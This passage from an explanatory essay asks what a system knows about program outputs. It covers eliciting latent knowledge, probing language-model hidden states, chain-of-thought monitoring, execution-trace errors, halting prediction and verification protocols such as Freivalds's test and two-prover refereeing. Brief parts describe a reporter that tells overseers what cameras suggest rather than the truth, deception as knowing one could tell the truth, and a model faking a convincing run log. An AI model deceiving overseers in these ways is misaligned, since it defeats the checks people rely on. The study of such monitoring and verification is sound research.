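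With numbers this small, the extractor could ignore Alice and try all 11 possible secrets, so we would learn nothing about her from its success. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find the secret from the published numeral on an ordinary computer. If a fast extractor gets the secret, it must have got it from Alice's program.

A secret can also be a long piece of reasoning. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for showing that you have a proof that a formula has no solution, while revealing little more than the proof's size. A company might use this to show that its design is free of some fault without revealing how the design works. The method certified about 62% more formulas from a set of standard tests than the system it builds on.

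### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI systems don't normally take part in protocols like Schnorr's, and we often want to ask them questions whose answers have no fast checker. In 2021 ARC, the nonprofit that later proposed heuristic estimators, described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A burglar might steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks normal. If the system predicts the picture by working out what the burglar did, its internal states contain the information that the diamond is gone.

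We would like a second program, a reporter, to read those states and report where the diamond is. But we can train a reporter only on cases where we already know the right answer. A reporter that describes what a person would conclude from the cameras could do equally well on those cases but would be wrong when the burglar comes.

We have to say what the system knows before we can say exactly what the reporter should report. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), distinguishes three levels of knowledge. The most generous level counts as knowledge everything that anyone could infer from the system's internal states, however long it takes. At this level, a system that knows how a row of dominoes is set up also knows how they will fall. Any system with the number RSA-2048 in its memory would also know its factors, so this level brings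 back logical omniscience.

At the middle level, a system knows something if a slightly different version of the system could report it without too much computing. Demski compares two people who own a book about a very fast sorting method. One can look up the method whenever she needs it, so for practical purposes she knows how to sort that way. The other has only an encrypted copy and no key, so he doesn't know how.

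The strictest level requires the system to know what it knows. Demski imagines believing that water is made of tiny demons while making exactly the same predictions as ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this believer would give the right account of water, but the believer doesn't know this. Demski thinks deception requires this level, since a deceiver has to know that it could tell the truth instead. He hasn't found a formal definition of this level.

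### L-knowledge

Demski offers a provisional definition of the middle level. We look for a program that reads the system's execution trace, a complete record of what the system did, and prints two bits. The first bit shows whether the program can answer our question in this situation. If it can, the second bit gives the answer. The program may abstain any number of times, but every answer it gives must be right.

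Let K be the program's length in bits and T its running time. The system has *L-knowledge* of the answer in a given situation if some program of this kind answers there and

K + log T < L.

The left-hand side is the same sum that Levin uses in Kt. A higher L lets the program do more work, so more things count as known.

The program needs to be able to abstain because a system can know something in one situation and not in another. If every sensor in the vault fails, there may be nothing in the trace that shows where the diamond is. A program that had to answer every time would be wrong in some of these cases. We would then have to conclude that the system never knows where the diamond is, even when all the sensors work.

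Asking only for a program that is right in the situation at hand does not solve the problem. For any yes-or-no question, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" meets that requirement, so every system would count as knowing the answer.

Demski concedes that a similar trick still works when programs can abstain. A program can print a stored answer in one particular situation and abstain in all others, so it is never wrong. It must contain enough information to recognise that situation, so the trick fails if L is low. If this takes 500 bits, for example, the cheating program counts only if L is somewhat more than 500. But a genuine translator, which turns the internal states of a large AI system into facts about diamonds, may need far more than 500 bits. If we set L high enough for the translator, the cheating program counts too.

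Demski doesn't think this matters much for safety, since a reporter does no harm by telling us truths the system didn't know. He worries more that the definition leaves out real knowledge. A program that is right 95% of the time doesn't qualify, so a system could have useful but imperfect information and no L-knowledge. There might also be a suitable program that runs quickly but is infeasible to find.

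### Knowledge that makes a difference

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, says instead that a model knows X only if it behaves differently depending on X and makes better predictions as a result. The vault system knows about the burglary if it uses the burglary to predict the picture. If nothing the system does depends on the burglar's shoe size, the system doesn't know it, even if a clever program could work it out from clues in the trace.

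This condition gives Christiano some hope that the problem is manageable. If the system has already worked out X and uses it, a reporter may not need to be much more complicated than the system itself. But he admits the definition isn't precise, and he would rather deal with cases where the system obviously knows something before the borderline ones.

Demski conjectures that a system whose plans depend on X has L-knowledge of X for some fairly low L. He doesn't prove this, but a proof would show that a reporter for L-knowledge could uncover any fact that a system was using against us.

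In an earlier proposal, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano didn't choose a single definition of what a program believes. He listed several ways of ascribing beliefs to it:

- We can ask the program questions and take its answers as its beliefs.
- We can assume that it has a goal and work out what it must believe for its behaviour to make sense. For example, a chess program's moves might suggest a belief that one side will win from a certain position.
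- We can look at how its behaviour depends on the facts.

Christiano illustrates the last method with a program that prints 1 when given the number 113,327. If it would have printed 0 had the number been composite, we can say that it knows 113,327 is prime. But 113,327 could not have been composite, and he isn't sure that anyone can make this "would have" precise. We can partly address this by trying other numbers. Given 113,323, which is 7 × 16,189, a program that tests for primes prints 0, while a program that always prints 1 still prints 1. As before, whether we say the program knows the answer depends on which question family we use.

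Different methods can ascribe different beliefs to the same program. If we assume a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves what it believes about chess, but if we assume it is trying to play like a human, we can infer from the same moves what it believes about humans. Christiano therefore wants a question-answering system that is better informed than the program under every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs. Roughly, this means that an observer who sees both the system's estimate and the program's supposed belief should always go with the system's estimate.

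Christiano considers a method reasonable only if it does not do the "hard work" itself, a condition he calls the least formal part of his proposal. Aaronson sets much the same condition for anyone who wants to play chess with a waterfall. One of Christiano's examples is a program that simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. The simulation determines what Alice will say next, but to find out we would have to translate the positions of a vast number of atoms into facts about people. It is unclear whether the simulation or the translator would have done the hard work.

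### Reading answers from language models

The same doubt arises when researchers look for answers inside language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read information from these numbers.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave sums such as 327 + 471 to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They recorded the hidden states at the equals sign, just before the model printed its answer. They used 800 sums, half of which the model got right, and kept 30% for testing.

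In the last few of the model's 26 layers, the better probes identified the first digit the model was about to print about 92% of the time. Other probes, trained on the same hidden states, identified the first digit of the *correct* sum more than 90% of the time. The model's mistakes were mostly in the first digit, so a probe that just copied the model's coming answer would have given the correct first digit only a little over half the time. By comparing the two digits, Sun and colleagues could predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model was about to make a mistake.

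However, the hidden states also contain the two numbers in the sum, so the probes could have learned to add. Sun and colleagues checked layer 5, where probes read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should have found the sum there too, but no probe did so reliably until much later layers. They conclude that the probes most likely clean up partial, noisy information that the model has already produced about the sum.

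This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the later layers may arrange the digits in a way that makes addition easier for a probe to learn from 560 examples. L-knowledge doesn't resolve this either. The simplest successful probe treats the ten digits as points on a circle and reads off an angle. It contains several thousand adjustable numbers, whereas a program that adds two three-digit numbers is very short. If we set L high enough to allow the probe, we also allow a reporter that reads the two numbers and does the addition itself.

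*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines only trials where a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A probe on the last layer identified the right value in 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times as often as chance. The paper describes the right value as "present but not used". By Christiano's definition, a model does not know a value that makes no difference to what the model does. Demski's definition also excludes such a value as knowledge, unless the probe can learn to abstain whenever it would be wrong.

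*Inside-Out* (2025) tests how well three models can tell right answers from wrong ones on four types of factual question. In all 12 combinations, a probe did better than any method that relied on the model's outputs. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Among the output-based methods, asking the model whether a given answer was true worked better than measuring how likely the model was to produce it, so some knowledge that seems hidden may show up in the outputs if the model is asked a different question.

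### Before the reasoning is finished

Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A probe could often read the final answer from the hidden states long before a monitor could predict it from the text. The effect was strongest on easy questions that mainly require recall. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to be working out the answer as they wrote.

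Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to stop the reasoning early. This cut the text by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. They also compared the probe with a method that forces the model to answer before it has finished reasoning. The model gives these answers itself, so they can't be something that only a probe worked out. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also makes the model answer early, cutting off its chain of thought after each step to find the point at which it settles on its final answer. It then trains a probe to recognise that point from the hidden states alone.

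In other tasks, a probe can detect little of the answer until the end. *Why2Speak* (2026) scores a probe's predictions of a model's decision at four points in the reasoning. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, hardly better than the 0.631 from the text alone. It jumped to 0.976 at the end, but by then the model had written out its reasons, and the probe may have read information copied from the text.

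A probe can also do well by recognising a hard question without finding any answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that hidden states from before the model writes any code predict whether that code will pass its tests. Prompt length could also predict this, so the paper removes whatever a linear function of length can explain and compares the probe with a prediction from length alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also controls for the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. After the control for difficulty, hidden states from early in the reasoning add little to comparisons across different questions, but they still help to tell a right answer from a wrong one when the model has tried the same question twice.

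### Letting the model do the decoding

Instead of relying on a probe alone, we can change a hidden state and watch what the model does. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a model would use an outside tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. They then pushed the hidden states in the direction the probe had identified. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new choice. The 79% result is strong evidence that the model was using the information, as Christiano's definition requires, but the 7% result is weaker evidence.

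*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles an extractor. The researchers ran a model twice on the same question, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to answer directly. They copied a single hidden state from the first run into the second and checked whether the model then answered correctly. On average, this worked for 17% of the hidden states from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's own later layers turned the hidden state into an answer, so no newly trained program could have computed it. But the second run also included the question, so the copied state may sometimes have contained only a useful intermediate step, from which the later layers computed the answer.

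The probes in these experiments were trained on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. ARC's problem is about questions that people can't answer, so we need to know whether a probe still works on questions unlike its training questions. Sun and colleagues ran a modest test of this by applying the probes they had trained on bare sums to the steps of word problems. The probes still detected mistakes with over 80% accuracy. When the model redid the steps that the probes flagged, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps and made none of the right ones wrong.

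Factoring would be a cleaner test of whether the model or the probe computed the answer. We can make as many questions with known answers as we like by multiplying pairs of large primes, and no publicly known method that a probe could have learned would feasibly recover the primes. If a simple probe could read the factors of new 600-digit numbers from a model's hidden states, we would have to conclude that the model had computed them. But no language model is known to be able to factor such numbers, so for now a probe would probably find nothing.

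## What language models know about the outputs of programs

Many language models can give the output of a short program. Suppose a program starts with 1 and 1, keeps adding the last two numbers to get the next, and prints the 20th number in the sequence. The output is 6,765, and a model can arrive at it in three ways.

The model can recall the number, which is the 20th Fibonacci number and appears in plenty of the text models learn from. It is then in the same position as Pars, who memorised a product from a reliable source. But this memory doesn't help if we change the starting numbers to 3 and 8.

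The model can also write out the sequence and do the additions one by one. This works for any starting numbers, so the model can answer every question in the family as long as it adds correctly and has enough room to write out the steps.

A language model can also run the program with a tool. It then knows the output the way we know the product of two numbers after reading it off a calculator. It relies on the tool and doesn't need to understand the program. This method is limited to what the tool can do, so a model that starts program B will wait as long as we would.

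The answer "6,765" looks the same however the model got it. With the new starting numbers, the output is 41,200, and a model that gives this answer without tools has probably computed it.

### Why a model has to write down its steps

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a fixed number of layers to choose each new token. A model with 60 layers therefore does only 60 rounds of work per token, while a program may take thousands of steps, each of which depends on the one before. But the model also reads the tokens it has written, so it can write down an intermediate result and continue from there.

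Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add. Their answer depends on how the number of tokens written before the answer grows with n, the length of the question:

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in a small class called TC0 |
| About log n | Solve only problems that need about log n bits of working memory |
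| About n | Simulate any finite automaton |
| A polynomial in n | Solve exactly the problems in P |

TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of components that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Each component can test whether enough of its inputs are on. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC0. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Most theorists think some finite automata solve problems that are not in TC0.

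For example, suppose we put five objects in a row and rearrange them again and again. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that keeping track of them is at least as hard as simulating any finite automaton. If the theorists are right, no transformer can keep track of the objects for every number of rearrangements without writing anything down. A suitable transformer can do it if it writes about one token per rearrangement.

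The positive results are about an idealised transformer. Its attention covers only earlier tokens, and gives equal weight to all the ones it selects and none to the rest. It rescales its internal numbers slightly more flexibly than a standard model does, and the precision of those numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with the right parameters exists, but not that training will find it. They also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may be far too many in practice.

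The time hierarchy theorem still applies to a model that writes out its steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens in about t^2 + n^2 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. We saw that no method can always predict the output of a program limited to 2^n steps in far fewer than 2^n steps. A transformer that could predict all these outputs would therefore have to write roughly 2^(n/2) tokens or more.

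### Predicting what short programs print

In *CRUXEval*, an early test of this ability, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) gave twenty models 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input, and asked what each function would return. GPT-4 did best, with 81% correct when it wrote out its reasoning. Code Llama 34B, a model from Meta, got 46%. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), Code Llama had also written the functions, and Gu and colleagues had removed any that needed complex arithmetic or a large number of steps. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow short programs, but not whether it can follow longer ones.

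Models normally learn about code by reading it. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) describes an attempt to teach them what code does, using records of about 300,000 Python functions as they ran. Each record, called an execution trace, lists every line the computer executes and the values of the variables after it runs. If x is 3 and the next line is "y = x + 1", the trace shows that line and then the value of y, which is 4.

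*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) did this on a much larger scale. Its Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on traces of more than 120 million functions. To measure the effect of the traces, the team compared two smaller models whose training differed only in whether it included them. The model trained without traces answered 44.6% of CRUXEval's output questions correctly, and the one trained with them answered 73.9%.

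The team also compared several ways of getting an output from CWM itself:

| How CWM answers | Correct | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the output directly | 66.6% | – |
| Writes only the final entry of a trace | 58.1% | – |
| Writes the full trace | 87.7% | 497 |
| Reasons in ordinary language | 94.3% | 1,164 |

CWM can find about two-thirds of the outputs within its fixed number of layers, and most of the others if it can write before answering. Its score is then 94.3%, which means it misses only about 46 of the 800 functions, so the test is of little use for telling good models apart.

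CWM's developers hope to extend it into a "neural debugger" that could jump to a later line of a program in constant time. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) pursues this idea. The time hierarchy theorem implies that such jumps can't be correct for every program, but they could be for the many programs that have shortcuts.

### Small errors over many steps

A model that follows a program step by step needs to get every step right. If it gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all t steps right with probability p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is about 37%.

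| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small improvements in accuracy matter more than they seem to. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks like a minor gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the model reliable for ten times as many steps.

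They then tested whether real errors behave this way. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the method and all the information it needed, so it only had to carry out the steps.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy per turn actually fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to a wrong total.

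To find out why, they edited the record of the conversation. The model did better at turn 100 when they replaced its earlier answers with correct ones, and worse when they put in more wrong answers. The models had learned to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a series of mistakes may be another mistake. Because of this effect, the simple formula overestimates how well models do on long tasks. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer didn't show the effect, perhaps because they worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers.

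Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model they tested could add more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may well be able to add more.

The limit of six comes from what these models have learned, not from Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so the theorem doesn't rule it out for a transformer that writes nothing down, and Sinha and colleagues concede that a model could in theory do all of the additions in parallel.

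If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean about one mistake in every 10,000 steps. That is impressive for a language model but poor for a computer. To have an even chance of finishing the 80 trillion squarings in Rivest's puzzle without a mistake, a machine can make at most about one mistake per 115 trillion squarings on average. A model is much more likely to get a long exact calculation right by running the code.

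### What goes wrong in a long trace

A wrong output doesn't show which part of the work went wrong. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) separated two possible causes using Barrington's kind of problem. Each program had five variables and up to 128 lines, and each line rearranged the variables' values. CWM had to write out each line, followed by the new values.

CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, and GPT-5 also got worse as the programs got longer. But Rahmani looked at CWM's traces and found that it usually rearranged the values correctly. Its typical mistake was to write the wrong line of the program next, which made every later value wrong. When he supplied the correct line at each step, CWM still got all five final values right in 90% of the programs with 128 lines.

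CWM also had trouble with text. Rahmani chose 15 simple operations on strings, such as cutting off part of a string or adding something to the end, and CWM got them right about 95% of the time on average. If errors were independent, it should have got a chain of five operations right about 79% of the time, but it got only 25% right. On chains of the same length with numbers, lists and other kinds of data, it made no mistakes, though there were only ten examples of each kind.

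Rahmani blames the way models divide text into tokens. CWM encodes "-." on its own as a single token. In the string "a-.-.b", the same characters are divided between different tokens, so a model that has to split the string at "-." has no "-." token to split at. Like Shapiro's rigged numerals, though less severely, this encoding makes an easy question hard.

He also altered programs without changing what they did. For instance, he split a line with several nested operations into separate lines, so that the intermediate values appeared in the trace. This raised CWM's score on CRUXEval from 85.0% to 90.4%. But he altered only the programs on which CWM had already failed, so the score could hardly have gone down. The result shows that some failures come from values that CWM doesn't write out. To find out whether its successes depend on familiar wording, we would have to alter the programs it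 gets right.

### One class of numbers at a time

A model that gets most of the questions in a family right may or may not have a method for the whole family. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, almost completely determined which was the case for small transformers trained on one task.

The task comes from the Collatz conjecture. If a number n is odd, we replace it with (3n + 1)/2, and if it is even, we halve it. Starting from an odd number, we apply the first rule until the result is even, then halve until it is odd again. The model has to give that final odd number without writing out any steps.

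| Start | In binary | While odd | While even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1001 | 14 | 7 |
| 11 | 1011 | 17, 26 | 13 |
| 13 | 1101 | 20 | 10, 5 |
| 5 | 101 | 8 | 4, 2, 1 |

The procedure has two loops, and the last few binary digits of the starting number determine how many times each one runs. For example, we apply the first rule once for each 1 at the end.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, each on numbers written in a different base, from 2 to 57. Each was trained on about 300 million random examples with starting numbers of up to a trillion. Almost none of the test numbers had appeared in training. The models for bases 16, 24 and 32 got 99.7% right, while the base 11 model got 37% and the base 3 model got 25%.

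The base-11 model, which was right 37% of the time, was nearly always right about numbers that end in 001 or 1011 in binary, like 9 and 11 in the table, and nearly always wrong about the rest. During training, the models learned such classes of numbers one at a time, in the same order whatever the base, and their accuracy jumped with each one.

The models' mistakes also followed a pattern. In over 90% of them, the model did the right arithmetic but ran a loop the wrong number of times. The base-11 model, for instance, had learned to halve only once. If it treated small numbers like large ones, it would answer 10 for 13 and 4 for 5.

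These models had clearly not just memorised examples, since each gave the right answer for tens of thousands of test numbers, almost all of which were not in its training data. But they hadn't learned the whole procedure. Even the base-24 model was wrong about every number whose binary form ends in eleven or more 1s. Only about one odd number in 1,024 is of this kind, so these failures barely affect the model's average score.

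When Charton and Narayanan added more numbers ending in many 1s to the training data, the base-24 model's score rose to 100%, rounded to the nearest tenth. The same change ruined the models for odd bases. Better examples can therefore increase the range of inputs a model gets right, but a perfect score on random numbers doesn't show that it has learned the whole procedure.

Large language models have seen far more varied data, and they can write out the loops, so we can't assume they fail in the same way. But the experiment shows that a model can do more than match familiar cases and still not have a fully correct method. Its method can be correct for one part of a question family and wrong for another, and we may find the boundary only if we know where to look.

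### Predicting whether a program halts

Following a trace can never show that a program runs forever, so questions about halting require a different kind of reasoning. CWM's developers tested models on 230 small Python programs, half of which halt on every input. A model that claimed a program could run forever had to supply an input that made it do so. CWM got 37% right when it answered directly, worse than always saying "halts". It got 94% when it reasoned first, as did Qwen3-32B.

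The developers expected the task to be hard because the halting problem is undecidable. But people who collect test programs choose ones whose behaviour somebody has already worked out. The developers also caution that their programs are much simpler than real software.

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, used 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software that analyses other programs. A program may receive any of a range of inputs, and the question is whether it halts on all of them. A model that answers "no" must also supply a witness, a graph that describes an endless path through the program, which a separate tool then checks. The competition punishes mistakes severely:

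| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says that the program always halts | 2 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly says that it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says that it always halts | −32 |

Sultan and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and counted any disagreement as "unknown". On this basis GPT-5 would have come second in the competition and Claude Sonnet 4.5 third, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. (The models and the tools had different amounts of computing, so this isn't a comparison of efficiency.)

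Even when GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, its witness was valid only 41% of the time. The invalid witnesses were all well-formed graphs, but they didn't describe a real endless path.

This might mean that the model often guesses correctly without understanding why the program runs forever. But the graph is an awkward format, so Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler one. Suppose a program keeps subtracting 1 from a whole number x until x reaches 0. The program runs forever exactly when x starts out negative, so in the simpler format the model only has to answer "x < 0". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition 87% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 80% for a valid graph. On 40 programs with more complicated conditions, it gave the right one 77% of the time. So at least for short programs, the model can usually identify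 why a program runs forever as well as whether it does.

The competition's programs are public, and the models may have seen them during training. Sultan and colleagues found that renaming the functions and variables didn't change the results. This rules out memory that depends on names, but the models could still have recognised a program's structure. The conditions are better evidence against memorisation, because nobody had published them in this form. The models also did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several processes at once. Sultan and colleagues leave more thorough alterations to future work, and don't claim to have shown that the models understand programs in general.

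### When a model should say that it isn't sure

Under the competition's scoring, a model should answer "unknown" unless it is more than about 94% confident. If it says that a program always halts, it gains 2 points if it is right and loses 32 if it is wrong, so it can expect to gain only if its probability of being right is more than 32/34. The threshold is the same when the model has a valid witness and says that a program can run forever.

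GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, returned "unknown" 26% of the time and still scored −5,145 with one attempt per program. Returning "unknown" every time would have scored 0. When ten attempts all had to agree, its score rose to 546, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 225 to 2,895. So when these models were wrong, they often gave a different answer on another attempt. GPT-5 gained least from the rule because its attempts already agreed on 97% of the programs.

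Comparing a model's attempts is a useful way to spot mistakes, but it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. In an extreme example, the base-15 and base-17 Collatz models were right or wrong together on 98% of the test numbers, because they had learned the same classes. Using one to check the other would have missed most of their errors.

We can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Its percentages are well calibrated if, for instance, about 90 of every 100 outputs that it gives with 90% confidence are right. Sultan and colleagues asked only for verdicts, so we can't tell from their results whether the models could give well-calibrated percentages. A well-calibrated model that follows programs step by step would be less confident about longer runs. If it had 99% accuracy per step and its errors were independent, it should be about 90% confident after 10 steps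 and about 37% confident after 100.

Even good calibration may not help with a particular output. If the base-24 Collatz model gave 99.7% confidence to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on random numbers. But it would also give 99.7% confidence to its wrong answer for a number ending in eleven 1s.

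## How to check a claim to know an output

When an AI system tells us what a program prints, it may be claiming only that the output is y. It may also be claiming that it has a method for answering every question of that kind, or that it ran the program. Each of these claims can be true when the others are false, so they need different evidence.

Rivest could have announced the correct solution to his time-lock puzzle in 1999 without doing 80 trillion squarings. So a correct output is poor evidence that anyone ran the program. A log of the run is better evidence, but a language model can write a convincing log without running anything. The log therefore has to come from a machine the model doesn't control.

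We can test a claim to have a method by making up new questions. If a system factors twenty 600-digit numbers that we have just produced by multiplying primes, it can't have done so by luck. But a method can work for most of a family of questions and always fail on a small part of it, as happened with the Collatz models. So we should include unusual questions as well as random ones, or ask for the method and a proof that it is correct.

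Claims about how a result was produced are often the hardest to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers and said that nearly all of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. The proofs may be correct even if OpenAI's account of how they were produced is wrong.

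The rest of this section is mainly about the claim that the output is y.

### Running the program again

The simplest check is to run the program ourselves and compare the outputs. This catches accidents, such as a memory chip that flips a bit. But it takes as long as the first run, and we may have asked the system only because we couldn't run the program ourselves.

A second run repeats any mistake built into the program or the processor. In *State of the Art Report*, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) call this a major drawback of checking cloud computing by replication. The usual methods assume that failures are unrelated, but the machines in a data centre often have the same hardware and software.

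### Certificates, short and long

With a certificate we don't have to repeat the work. If someone gives us a factor of RSA-2048, one division confirms it.

We saw that nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short for showing that a formula has *no* solution. Long certificates are still useful. Suppose a formula requires all four of these to be true:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
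4. not x or not y

The first two conditions force x to be true whatever y is. The last two force x to be false, so the formula has no solution. A certificate is a list of small steps like these, each of which follows from earlier lines, and a checker only has to go through them.

Programs that solve such formulas have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so they are likely to contain bugs. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe how developers have dealt with this over the past two decades by making the solver write a certificate as it works, with hints that identify the earlier lines each step uses. The checker can be a small program that has been proved correct, and checking is now faster than solving.

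The certificate may still be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that however we colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². Their certificate took up about 200 terabytes.

### Freivalds's test

If we accept a small risk of error, we can check some answers that have no certificate. For example, Freivalds's 1977 test checks a claimed product of two square grids of numbers without multiplying the grids.

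Let the grid G have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let the grid H have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose someone claims the last number is 51. We choose a column r of two entries, each randomly 0 or 1. To multiply a grid by r, we multiply each number in a row by the matching entry of r and add the results. We multiply H by r, then multiply G by the resulting column, and compare the final column with the claimed product multiplied by r.

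| r | G × (H × r) | Claimed product × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Passes |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | Passes |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Caught |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Caught |

Two of the four possible columns expose the mistake. A wrong product of any size has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing. To see why, suppose we fix every number in r except the one that multiplies a wrong entry. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so the sides can agree for at most one of the two values.

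Each repeat of the test with a new random column halves the chance that a wrong product passes every round. After 20 rounds, that chance is less than one in a million. For grids of 1,000 by 1,000, those 20 rounds take about 120 million operations, while the school method takes about 2 billion.

This test has the two properties that theorists require of any such check, which *Proof of All* (Barbara, 2019) explains informally. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts valid claims, and *soundness* means that almost nothing can make it accept a false one. A practical check may have an error rate of nearly one half, because repeating the check soon makes the error rate negligible.

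The guarantee holds even if someone designed the wrong product to deceive us, as long as nobody can predict our random choices.

### Two provers who disagree

If two systems run the same deterministic program and report different outputs, we can find out which is wrong with very little work, even if the program does something other than multiply grids.

Suppose a program starts with 1, and at each step it multiplies by 3 and keeps the last two digits. After eight steps, one prover reports 61 and the other reports 51.

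| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prover | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 43 | 29 | 87 | 61 |
| Second prover | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 43 | 39 | 17 | 51 |

A referee, who hasn't seen the table, asks both provers for the number after step 4. They agree on 81, so the dispute is about the second half. She asks about step 6, where they disagree, and then about step 5, where they agree, so the dispute must be about how to get from step 5 to step 6. She works out 43 × 3 = 129, keeps the last two digits, 29, and rules for the first prover.

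Each question halves the part of the run in dispute. For a run of 2^20 steps, or just over a million, the referee needs 20 questions and then checks one step. For the 80 trillion squarings in Rivest's puzzle, she would need 47 questions.

When a real program runs, the machine's memory may hold billions of symbols at each step, so the provers send only a short fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is computed so that nobody can feasibly find two memories that share one. For the final check, the provers reveal the few symbols that the disputed step uses, along with data that lets the referee check them against the fingerprint. Woodcock and colleagues describe a protocol of this kind by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum. It gives the right answer as long as at least one prover is honest, and the referee doesn't need to know in advance which one.

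If both provers make the same mistake, there is no dispute to settle, so two copies of one AI model would be a poor choice of provers.

### The sum-check protocol

With a single prover, no one else can object to a false step. In the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in the early 1990s, the verifier instead checks the prover's claims by asking random questions.

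The prover claims to know the total of a formula over all combinations of 0s and 1s. Take the formula

g(x, y, z) = 2xy + yz + 3x

There are eight combinations, and the prover claims that the eight values add up to 18. The prover and verifier agree to calculate modulo 101, though no number in this example reaches 101.

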